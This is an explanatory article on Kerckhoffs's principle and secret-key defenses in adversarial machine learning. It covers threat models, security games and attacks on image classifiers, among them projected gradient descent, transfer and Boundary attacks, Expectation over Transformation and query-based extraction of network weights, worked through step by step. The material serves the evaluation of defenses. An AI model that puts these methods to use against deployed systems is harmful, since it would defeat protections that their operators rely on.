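# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret-key defenses in adversarial machine learning

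## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and how did it reach machine learning?

Kerckhoffs's principle is a design rule from cryptography. It says that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the enemy doesn't have the key, a small secret that users can change whenever they like. Most civilian encryption follows this rule. The algorithm is public, and security depends on a short random number that is kept secret. The opposite practice, relying on attackers not knowing how the system works, is called security through obscurity.

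Researchers have since applied the rule to adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems under deliberate attack. Much of that field concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Examples include a photograph with faint noise added, or a malicious PDF file padded with harmless content until a malware detector lets it through. Many proposed defenses work only while the attacker lacks some piece of information. A few of their designers openly followed cryptographers and built a key into the classifier. Kerckhoffs's principle only partly settles whether such a key is a legitimate secret, and it does not settle whether the key stops attacks.

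### A rule for armies with telegraphs

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article addressed a practical problem in the French army, which left ciphers almost entirely to its commanders in chief, although its better generals wanted every head of a column or outpost to have one. A few people exchanging letters for a while can rely on any ingenious trick, but an army that needs one method for years cannot, because its officers have no way to agree on a new arrangement quickly and the enemy will sooner or later capture some of their papers.

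He set six requirements for a military cipher:

1. It must be undecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must do no harm if it falls into the enemy's hands.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
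6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

The second requirement is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" he meant secrecy of the material part of the system, such as the tables, code dictionaries and machines that a user needs, rather than of the key. He argued that even if no clerk commits treason, a dictionary in many hands is at risk in every engagement that any of its holders fights. For that reason alone he condemned the code dictionary that the army was then using. He also rejected an improved grille designed by Fleissner, an Austrian colonel. A grille is a metal plate with holes through which the sender writes the letters, turning the plate as he goes. Fleissner's changes seemed to Kerckhoffs to have made it undecipherable, but he considered it unsuitable for war because it depended on secrecy.

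Kerckhoffs also complained that people trusted ciphers nobody had tested. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the ministry of war on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted military schools to teach the army's cipher openly, along with codebreaking, so that officers would learn which mistakes reveal a key.

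The third requirement gets much less attention. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who quote the second often forget the clause about replacing the key. The third requirement covers the loss of the key, as the second covers the loss of the design. But Kerckhoffs was wary of relying on key replacement. Some officers held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders soon become outdated and the army can always change keys. He replied that a besieged commander's message to a relieving army stays valuable for longer, and that breaking one message exposes every other message under the same key. He added that nobody should count on orderly key changes during a long campaign.

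### The enemy knows the system

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon turned Kerckhoffs's principle into a mathematical assumption. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$. The key determines which one is used, and $T_i$ is chosen with probability $p_i$. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the family and the probabilities but not which transformation was chosen. Secrecy then comes entirely from the enemy's uncertainty about the key, so a family with only one transformation provides none, however complicated that transformation is.

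Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, and he expected the objection that real codebreakers often do not. His first answer was to treat whatever the enemy doesn't know about the system as part of the key, such as whether a message uses a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher. Hiding the type of cipher then adds little secrecy, because a choice among three equally likely types adds less than two bits to the key. His second answer was that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since anyone who runs a secret system must expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

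A large number of possible keys doesn't guarantee security either. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. But Shannon noted that once an enemy has intercepted about 50 letters of enciphered English, usually only one message fits. The cipher meets Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements but fails the first.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder brought the idea to computer systems in 1975 as "open design", one of their eight principles for protecting stored information. They wrote that protection should depend on the possession of keys or passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance. An open design lets many reviewers examine the mechanism without endangering it, and lets skeptical users check it before trusting it. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. They offered all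 eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

The reasoning behind all these versions is much the same. A design is present in source code, manuals, every shipped copy and the memories of former employees, and once it leaks, the owner has to invent another. A key can be kept in one guarded place, and generating a new one takes almost no effort. In the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) extends this reasoning to security systems of every kind, arguing that any secret is a point where the system can break, so secrets should be few and easy to replace.

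An engineer can design a system to withstand attackers who know how it works and still keep the design secret. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that this secrecy may well make a well-built system harder to attack, because attackers must first work out how it operates. Relying on the secrecy, however, is risky and breeds false confidence.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

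A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image represented as a list of pixel brightnesses, and returns a score for each possible label. It predicts the label with the highest score. Its behavior depends on its weights, and a neural network may have many millions of them. Training sets the weights using a loss, $L(f(x), y)$, which is small when the scores favor the correct label $y$ and large when they favor another label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss, and training repeats this adjustment many times.

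An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how fast.

Very small changes can be enough, as a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$ shows. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is $w$, so if every input value moves by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, the score falls by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of all the $|w_i|$. For an image with 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), weights with an average absolute value of 0.01, and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, the score drops by almost 1, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Neural networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

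The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, an influential guide to testing defenses, count $x'$ as an adversarial example for $x$ if $D(x, x') \le \varepsilon$ and the classifier gets $x'$ wrong. $D$ is some measure of distance, for images often the largest change to any single pixel. The budget is there so that the true answer stays the same: a cat with a brightness change of 8/255 is still a cat. One common measure of robustness is then the expected worst-case loss,

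$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets makes the formula hard to evaluate. A tester can estimate a classifier's average error by drawing a few hundred inputs and counting the mistakes, but can't find the worst case this way. Carlini and colleagues note that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible too, so researchers run an attack and count how many inputs the classifier still labels correctly.

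Papers in the field therefore report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since further attacks can only lower it, so a figure of 80% against a poor attack is weak evidence that the classifier is robust.

The strength of a possible attack depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's answers to queries, either the predicted label alone or the label with scores. Anything in between is gray-box, and most secret-key defenses are designed for this setting.

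### Four ways to attack

The basic white-box method is projected gradient descent. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that they first presented in 2013, used an early form of it on detectors of malicious PDF files. Their procedure takes a step that lowers the detector's "malicious" score and, if the altered sample has strayed beyond the permitted distance from the original, moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops improving. They did not settle for a sample that only just crossed the decision boundary, because the defender could catch it by shifting the threshold a little. They wanted the detector to be confidently wrong. The version now common for images climbs the loss instead:

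$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the sign keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ limits each pixel's total change to $\varepsilon$.

The gradient attack needs the model's weights. An attacker without them can use a transfer attack, which Biggio and colleagues also described. The attacker collects data of the same kind as the target's training data, labels it by querying the target if possible, and trains a surrogate model on it. The attacker then runs the gradient attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting examples to the target. Models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses, so many of these examples also work on the target.

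Transfer also defeats gradient masking, a condition in which a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how masking often arises by accident in models trained on adversarial examples. Examples computed on a different, unmasked model did more damage to such a model than examples computed on the model itself, so direct attacks made the model look more robust than it was.

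Some systems, such as decision trees, have no useful gradient. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first ten years, an attacker facing a decision tree can again run the gradient method on a differentiable surrogate. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) applies a similar idea to a single step without a useful gradient. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real defense forwards and replaces the rounding with a smooth stand-in only when computing gradients backwards. Since rounding hardly changes the picture, the stand-in can be the identity function, which computes the gradients as if the rounding step were absent. Choosing a good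 stand-in is much easier for an attacker who knows what the step does.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is for defenses that draw random values at each prediction, such as a random resizing of the image. The gradient for one draw may be misleading for the next, so the attacker averages over many:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y),$$

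where $f_r$ is the classifier with random draw $r$, and $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the attacker's own draws from the distribution $R$. The attacker never has to guess the draw that the defender will make. Knowing $R$ is enough, and $R$ is part of what Shannon's enemy knows already.

### The principle enters the field

An early explicit appeal to the principle came from work on poisoning, in which the attacker slips crafted data into the training set. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied a simple detector that averages normal network traffic and flags whatever lies too far from the average. They cited Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. They concluded that the learned model could not stay secret either, because anyone listening to the same traffic collects roughly the same data and computes roughly the same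 average. So they assumed that the attacker knows the exact model at every moment. This second assumption does not follow from Kerckhoffs's principle, and the difference matters for later work. Learned weights come from data, and other people can often get similar data, whereas nobody can work out a randomly drawn key from facts about the world.

In their evasion paper, Biggio and his co-authors varied the attacker's knowledge. They tested each detector against an attacker with perfect knowledge and against one with limited knowledge, who knew the features and the type of classifier but had neither the trained model nor its training data. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, published the following year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) divided that knowledge into five parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned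 parameters, and feedback from the running system. They wrote that assuming perfect knowledge may be too pessimistic but gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance. Assuming that the attacker does not know the features or the algorithm makes the classifier look safer, but that extra safety is security through obscurity. They asked designers who assume a secret to justify it well, and noted that security studies often assume the attacker knows at least the algorithm and the features. That minimum does not include the learned parameters, so a defender could still claim them as the secret.

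By 2018, researchers were drawing on the cryptographic tradition in two different ways. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* went through Saltzer and Schroeder's principles in turn and discussed gradient masking under open design. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) used Kerckhoffs's second requirement as a blueprint. Since a secure system may have a key, the paper gave the classifier one. Its attacker knows the architecture, has the training and test data, and can observe the output for any input, but cannot access one secret block. The paper deliberately excluded white-box attackers because no keyed system is meant to resist an attacker who holds the key.

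The following year, Carlini and colleagues published a guide that stated the principle more bluntly than any other work in the field. Other researchers had quickly broken most of the published defenses, and Carlini and colleagues blamed much of this on poor evaluation. They worked from the assumption that the attacker has complete knowledge of the defense's inner workings. They wrote that it is not reasonable to suppose that the algorithm stays secret "even in black-box threat models". A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and sees only the model's answers, but may well have read the paper that describes the defense. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

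Carlini and colleagues therefore demanded adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense by someone who understands it. Running older attacks at their default settings is not enough, because those attacks were tuned to older defenses. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for studying a "zero-knowledge" attacker, who is unaware that there is a defense. Carlini and David Wagner had used that setting in 2017 to show that some defenses failed even against such a weak attacker. In the 2019 guide, they regretted not having made this purpose explicit and asked others to stop citing the 2017 work in support of the setting.

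A claim of robustness means that no attack within the threat model succeeds. Testing against an uninformed attacker provides hardly any evidence for that claim, even though many real attackers are lazy or badly informed. The defender may still state a narrower threat model, and Carlini and colleagues insist that attackers who want to claim a break must then stay within it. But the defender cannot reasonably assume that nobody will find out how the defense works.

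This standard is stricter than Kerckhoffs's, because a full white-box test gives the attacker everything, including the key that Kerckhoffs let the defender keep secret. The 2019 guide allows a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it through queries. A cipher has a clearly identified key, but nobody has settled which part of a classifier may stay secret when the algorithm is public. Defenders have proposed the weights, the preprocessing, a scrambling pattern, planted features, random draws and even the choice of model.

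## What makes a secret legitimate?

A defender can call almost any part of a classifier the key, including parts an attacker could easily reconstruct. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues therefore sets conditions on what a defender may hide.

### Two tests

Carlini and colleagues say that a defender should explain why it is reasonable to keep a value secret. They add that a secret should generally meet at least two requirements. It should be easy to replace, which means that an efficient algorithm can generate a new one if the old one leaks. It should also be non-extractable, which means that an attacker cannot learn anything about it by querying the system.

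The first test is close to Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that users can change the key at will. The second test matters more for classifiers than it did for military telegrams, because a deployed classifier may accept queries from anyone, including inputs chosen by an attacker.

A defense that draws new random values for every prediction passes both tests. It replaces the secret with each prediction, and because the draws are independent, an attacker who learned a thousand of them would learn nothing from them about the next. Publishing the distribution from which the values are drawn does no harm.

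Now suppose the defender picks one random vector and adds it to the classifier's output every time. Replacing the vector takes no effort, so this defense passes the first test, but it fails the second. Say the undefended model gives an image the scores (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the server returns (2.3, 0.1, −0.8). An attacker who knows what scores to expect can subtract them and get the secret, (0.3, −0.4, 0.2), from a single query. Returning only the top label would slow the attacker down, but each label would still show which shifted score was largest, and that rules out some vectors.

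A legitimate secret can still be useless. Fresh randomness passes both tests, yet Carlini and colleagues warn that even an exponentially large space of random values may not make attacks exponentially harder. An attacker using Expectation over Transformation often needs only a moderate number of random draws to find an input that also works under new draws.

Taken literally, the second test would also disqualify nearly every keyed classifier, because any answer the key affects carries some information about the key. Most ciphers leak information about their keys too. For example, a few dozen letters of ciphertext are usually enough to break a simple substitution cipher. Modern cryptography requires only that no feasible computation can exploit the leak, and the test makes sense for classifiers if it is read the same way.

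*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposes a defense that scrambles small blocks of an image before classifying it, and applies both tests to the defense's key. It argues that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model, and that nobody can extract the key from the training data or the model. But replacing the key takes a full training run, whereas the user of a cipher only has to pick another number. The second claim also doesn't cover the attacker the test is about, one who queries the system, because the paper assumes that the attacker never sees an output computed under the correct key.

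### A defined key space

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* proposed two conditions in 2018. The secret transformation should not depend on the data, or the attacker might learn it from the training set. The key should also have at least as much entropy (uncertainty measured in bits) as the signal it protects. The entropy condition resembles Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, which holds even against an enemy with unlimited computing power. Practical ciphers don't meet that standard, and keyed classifiers needn't either if they can make attacks infeasible in some other way.

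*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) critiques a defense that relies on a secret pattern planted in the model. Carlini went through the 2019 checklist and then added a more basic fault that was not on it. AI-Guardian's designers had never defined the key space, the set of values from which the key comes. They suggested that users "try different patterns", so generating a new key was not a mechanical procedure.

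Without such a procedure, nobody can say how uncertain the attacker is. People who choose patterns by taste may choose predictable ones, as they do with passwords. The replaceability test also becomes meaningless, and a tester cannot draw sample keys to measure the defense's average performance.

Carlini also found two gaps in the evaluation. The designers had not tried an attack that averages over possible keys, nor had they tried to extract the secret by querying the model, although the whole defense depended on the secret.

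### The security game

Cryptographers make requirements like these precise with a game between an attacker and a defender. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) adapts this idea to classifiers. The attacker receives the perturbation budget, a set of natural samples and as much of the classifier's code as the threat model allows, and can ask for the label of any input. The attacker then submits altered samples, and the score is the share that stay within the budget and fool the classifier. Each natural sample counts only once, so the attacker cannot raise the score with trivial variations on a single success.

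This game puts no limit on label queries, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) include one in *SoK*. They describe each kind of attacker knowledge as an oracle, a source the attacker can consult, and their oracles for scores and labels track how many queries are left.

For a keyed classifier, the game goes as follows. The defender draws a key $K$ from the key space $\mathcal{K}$ by the published procedure and builds the classifier $f_K$. The attacker $A$ receives the public information $\Pi$, which covers the algorithm, the architecture, the training data and the probability of each key, and may send $q$ queries to $f_K$. For each natural input $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker returns an altered input $x'$. The robust accuracy of the defense is what remains against the best possible attacker:

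$$R(q) = \min_{A}\ \Pr\big[f_K(x') = y\big], \qquad K \sim \mathcal{K},\quad x' = A^{f_K,\,q}(\Pi, x, y),\quad D(x,x') \le \varepsilon.$$

The probability is taken over the key, the natural input and any randomness in the attack or the classifier. As with any robust accuracy, a real test gives only an upper bound on $R(q)$.

The formula counts wrong labels, regardless of whether the attacker has learned the key. It therefore goes beyond the non-extractability test, since an attacker who finishes the game knowing nothing about $K$ still wins if the classifier mislabels the inputs.

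An attacker with no queries can look for an input that works under many keys at once. The method is to draw keys $K_1, \dots, K_n$ from $\mathcal{K}$, train a surrogate model with each, and solve

$$\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_{K_i}(x'), y\big).$$

This is Expectation over Transformation with keys in place of random draws. It takes more compute when the key is used in training, because the attacker must train a new model for each key, whereas all the random draws can use the same weights. An attacker who can query the defended model can also give less weight in the average to keys that are less likely because they are inconsistent with the observed answers.

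So the choice of $q$ matters a great deal. The block-wise scrambling paper in effect sets it to zero. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) instead puts the classifier on a server that returns labels to anyone, and identifies these labels as the main factor behind more powerful black-box attacks. The server may also refuse to classify an input. Refusing an adversarial example counts as a success for the defender, but honest users must still get correct labels, so the server cannot succeed by refusing every input.

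### When the attacker has the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights normally has no need to query it. Sharad and colleagues observe that an attacker with full knowledge of a classifier can simulate its answers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum formalize this as an ordering of information sources, where one source dominates another if the attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first.

That ordering no longer holds when the classifier uses a key. Suppose the classifier first applies a secret transformation $t_K$ and then a network with weights $\theta$. An attacker who has $\theta$ but not $K$ cannot compute the classifier's answer to a new image, so queries are still useful. In the game, the attacker now receives $\Pi$ and the weights, written $\theta_K$ because the defender trained them on images transformed with $K$. The weights may therefore reveal something about $K$.

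Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, tested a defense that fits a small neural network to each image and gives the classifier that network's internal activations instead of the pixels. A 64-bit secret key determines the random numbers used in the fitting. The attacker has everything else, including the classifier's weights.

An attacker who has the model's weights can test guesses at the key offline, where no server limits the number of attempts. The attacker transforms some labeled images with a candidate key and counts how many the classifier gets right. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 random keys on 100 images each. The correct key gives about 93% accuracy, while the wrong keys averaged around 30% and the best reached 57%. Some of that 57% is luck, because with only 100 images per key, the best of 100,000 keys with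 a true accuracy of 30% would still score around 50%. Random guessing failed to find the key, as expected with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible keys.

An attacker who knows the weights can also attack without guessing the secret. In Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), the attacker freezes the known weights and trains a new network to replace the secret transformation. Once the two networks together classify ordinary images correctly, the attacker computes adversarial examples on them and sends these to the real system. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, PBA reduced robust accuracy to 35% for Rusu and colleagues' own defense and to zero for block-wise pixel scrambling.

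### Why a classifier is not a cipher

A good cipher produces unrelated outputs under different keys, but a classifier has to label a cat correctly under every key. If two keyed models each classify 93% of natural images correctly, both are right on at least 86% of them, whatever their keys. Transfer attacks show that models trained for the same task often share weaknesses too, although agreement on natural images does not logically imply this.

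Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, measured how well attacks computed on an ordinary model transfer to models that use a secret key. They trained one network on plain images and others on images scrambled with a key. The strongest of their four attacks, computed on the plain network, fooled a network keyed with 4 × 4 pixel shuffling on 99% of the images that both networks had classified correctly.

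Their setup exaggerates the resemblance. They enlarged 32-pixel images to 224 pixels, so a 4 × 4 block was smaller than one original pixel and shuffling it changed little. With 16 × 16 blocks, the success rate fell to 56%, and with a stronger encryption of the pixel values in blocks of that size, it fell to 24%. A key can therefore make models differ, but how much they differ depends on the transformation, and a long key does not guarantee a large difference.

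Another difference is that a ciphertext has to make sense only to someone with the key, whereas a classifier's labels have to make sense to every user, including the attacker. The attacker also knows the right label for any natural image and can use it to check a guess at the key. Even a wrong guess may partly work, while a wrong key for a modern cipher typically yields gibberish. In Rusu and colleagues' experiment, wrong keys gave about three times the accuracy of picking one of the ten labels at random.

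Queries on clear natural images reveal little about the key, because nearly every key gives the same label. The informative queries lie near the boundaries between classes, where models with different keys disagree. With ten classes, each label reveals at most 3.3 bits, so 20 well-chosen queries could in principle single out a 64-bit key. Finding those queries and working out which key fits may still be infeasible. A query can reveal much more if the model returns scores instead of only labels.

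If the key hardly changes the model's behavior, the attacker can craft the attack on a model with another key, or with none, but the more the key changes that behavior, the more the model's outputs reveal about it. Ciphers avoid this problem because their outputs depend on the key in ways that no known feasible computation can work out. A keyed classifier would need a similar property while still labeling natural images correctly.

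If a key is chosen uniformly at random from $\mathcal{K}$, an attacker who makes $g$ distinct guesses finds it with probability $g/|\mathcal{K}|$. A large key space therefore protects against guessing but not against other attacks, so it does not by itself make a secret legitimate.

### How to evaluate a defense that holds a key

A sensible evaluation begins by giving the attacker the key. An ordinary white-box attack should then succeed. If it fails, either the attack is faulty or the robustness comes from something other than the secret. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar check for randomized defenses: the tester fixes the random values, confirms that the attack works, and then gradually restores the randomness. Tanaka and colleagues had such a baseline, because their strongest attack succeeded every time when it used the same key. The difference in robust accuracy between when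 the key is hidden and when it is known is an estimate of how much secrecy contributes.

The tester should next try to recover the key through queries, using whatever the deployed system returns, and should report how many queries the attack was allowed.

The next attack averages over keys. Testers should run it on unkeyed models as well as on surrogates that use the same defense with other keys. The keyed surrogates look most like the target, but using them alone would have badly overestimated robustness in both experiments. Under Tanaka and colleagues' strongest attack, the model with 4 × 4 shuffling kept an accuracy of 70% when they computed the examples on a model with a different key, but less than 3% when they used the plain network. Rusu and colleagues' defense kept a robust accuracy of 76% against examples from ten surrogates with keys of the attacker's choosing, but only 39% against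 examples from one unkeyed model that had itself been trained on adversarial examples.

Finally, the game draws the key at random, so a test should cover several keys. Rusu and colleagues tried many attacks, but they report robust accuracy for a single defended classifier, and therefore for one key. Carlini trained 100 models with random secrets when testing each step of the extraction attack on AI-Guardian, which is much better evidence that the attack did not depend on the defender choosing an unlucky secret.

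### Obfuscation and keys in 2026

Some researchers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to their own defenses, including defenses against other kinds of attack. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied an attacker who shares a reprogrammable chip with a victim and infers from the chip's power use what image the victim's neural network is processing. The power use depends on how many 1s each pixel value has in binary. Their countermeasure replaces every value with a nearby one that has a different number of 1s, using the same public lookup table for all images. In Shannon's terms, this is a family with only one transformation.

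Citing Kerckhoffs, Etim and colleagues retrained the attacker's models on altered images. At the strongest setting, one model's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%, and another's from 52.9% to 54.7%. The second had reached 63.6% with no defense, so the defense still lowered its accuracy by about nine percentage points. But a victim using the same type of network lost 70 points, falling from 72.4% to 2.4%. Etim and colleagues call their method "a non-adaptive obfuscation technique" and conclude that a lasting defense would have to be randomized or depend on the input. Only randomization adds a secret, because an attacker can retrain on the results of a public rule even if the rule treats every image differently.

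In *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks*, Duan, Bai and Yang (2026) defend against an attacker who tampers with a model's stored weights rather than its inputs. They use a key, kept in protected hardware, to reorder and rescale the network's channels (the parallel feature detectors within a layer), which makes the most sensitive ones harder for the attacker to find. A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders. Even so, they write, "We do not claim cryptographic secrecy", and concede that statistics stored with the model may reveal rough groups of channels.

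In one test, an attack that combined such clues with knowledge of the defense's other parts caused errors on 60% of the images that the model had previously classified correctly, compared with 93% for an unprotected model. The reordering step leaves the network's outputs identical under every key, which suits its purpose but also means that this key does nothing to stop adversarial examples, even though it has 10⁸⁹ possible values.

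## Can the weights or the preprocessing be the secret?

A company can publish its algorithm but keep the trained weights on a server and show users only the answers, which denies attackers the gradient that a white-box attack needs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes this as one of the usual precautions, along with shipping the model inside a product and obfuscating the code. Secure inference, a family of cryptographic protocols, hides the weights from the user and the input from the company while computing an answer, but it doesn't hide what the answer itself reveals.

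The first test of a secret in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues is whether the defender can easily replace it, and weights do badly on this test. Training a new network may need expensive data, many trial runs to tune the settings and a costly final run. The new network is also likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses, so a thief who has the old weights still has an excellent surrogate, whereas a stolen cipher key doesn't help to read messages sent under the next key.

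The second test is whether queries reveal anything about the secret. They are likely to reveal something about the weights, because the network computes every answer from them. Recovering the weights exactly is hard, but most attackers don't need to.

### Attacks that never recover the weights

An attacker can get around hidden weights with a transfer attack, using a surrogate model trained on the target's answers. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 that this takes little data. They had the target label a small starting set and trained a surrogate on it. They then created new queries by moving each input in a direction that quickly changed the surrogate's answer. With repetition, the surrogate approximated the target's class boundaries. According to the survey *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022), researchers ran such attacks against prediction services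 from Amazon and Google.

An attacker can also search for an adversarial input by querying the target directly. If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate one entry of the gradient by slightly changing one pixel value and comparing the scores before and after. A full gradient takes about 3,000 queries for a 32 × 32 color image. Other attacks don't use the gradient. The Square attack, which Rusu and colleagues included in their tests, changes a randomly placed square patch and keeps the change if the scores move toward a wrong answer.

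*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the labels that the target returns. The attacker starts with an image that the target already gets wrong, such as a picture of something else, and moves it toward the original photograph in small, partly random steps. After each step the attacker asks for the label and undoes the step if the answer has become correct. The image moves along the class boundary and gets steadily closer to the original. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the results were competitive with the best gradient attacks. The paper also reports applying the method to two systems from the image-recognition company Clarifai without access to their weights.

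These searches can take many thousands of queries, so hidden weights do raise the price of an attack. They don't remove any adversarial examples.

### Reading weights off the answers

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treat a neural network as a function whose weights are a secret key, and an attacker who chooses its inputs as a codebreaker mounting a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist such attacks. Neural networks were not designed to resist them, so the three thought it would be "deeply surprising" if they did.

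Their attack works on networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With one hidden layer and a single output, the whole network is

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(w_j \cdot x + b_j,\ 0) + c,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias of neuron $j$, and $a_j$ is the weight on its output. As long as no neuron switches on or off, this function is linear. Its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease lies where some neuron's sum passes through zero. A point on a crease is called a critical point.

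Along any straight line through the input space, the output is a chain of straight segments. The attacker first finds a bend where two segments meet. If the slopes at the two ends of an interval differ, the interval contains a bend, and the attacker repeatedly halves the interval to locate it.

Next, the attacker measures the slope in every input direction on both sides of the crease. All other neurons behave the same on both sides, so subtracting one set of slopes from the other cancels their contributions and leaves $\pm a_j w_j$. Suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1), bias −1 and output weight 3. The point (1, 1) is critical, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The slopes on the two sides differ by (6, −3), which gives the weights up to a factor of 3. The neuron's sum must be zero at the critical point, so the recovered bias is −(6 − 3) = −3, also three times the true value. The factor doesn't matter,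 because tripling a neuron's weights and bias while dividing its output weight by three leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

The sign matters because weights (−6, 3) with bias 3 describe the same crease but make the neuron active on the opposite side. If the layer is narrow enough, the attacker can construct inputs that raise or lower one neuron's sum without changing the others. Moving to the inactive side doesn't change the output, which reveals the sign. In wider layers, the 2020 attack had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

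Deeper networks have creases from every layer, so the attacker takes readings at many critical points. Readings of the same first-layer neuron are identical up to scale at any critical point, while readings of deeper neurons vary with which neurons are active in earlier layers. The vectors that recur therefore belong to the first layer. Once the attacker has recovered that layer, they can easily compute its outputs for any input. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the attacker can repeat the process there and continue layer by layer.

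Recovering the weights gets harder with each layer for two reasons. At a typical point, about half of the previous layer's neurons output zero, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial measurements from several points. Errors also grow, so an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer can become 10⁻⁴ in the second and spoil the recovery of the third, unless the attacker refines each layer's weights before moving on.

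The 2020 attack used these methods to copy a digit classifier with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, with about 3 million queries. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But the network had only one hidden layer, and the attacker knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and saw the raw output in 64-bit precision.

### From raw outputs to labels

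*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, by Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), removed the first obstacle, the search over signs. Its method nudges the input in a direction that changes one neuron's sum a lot and the others only a little. The change reaches the output only if the neuron is active, because otherwise the ReLU blocks it. Repeating this test at about 200 points per neuron usually gave the right sign. With special methods for the first and last layers, the attack found all the signs in a network of eight hidden layers in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

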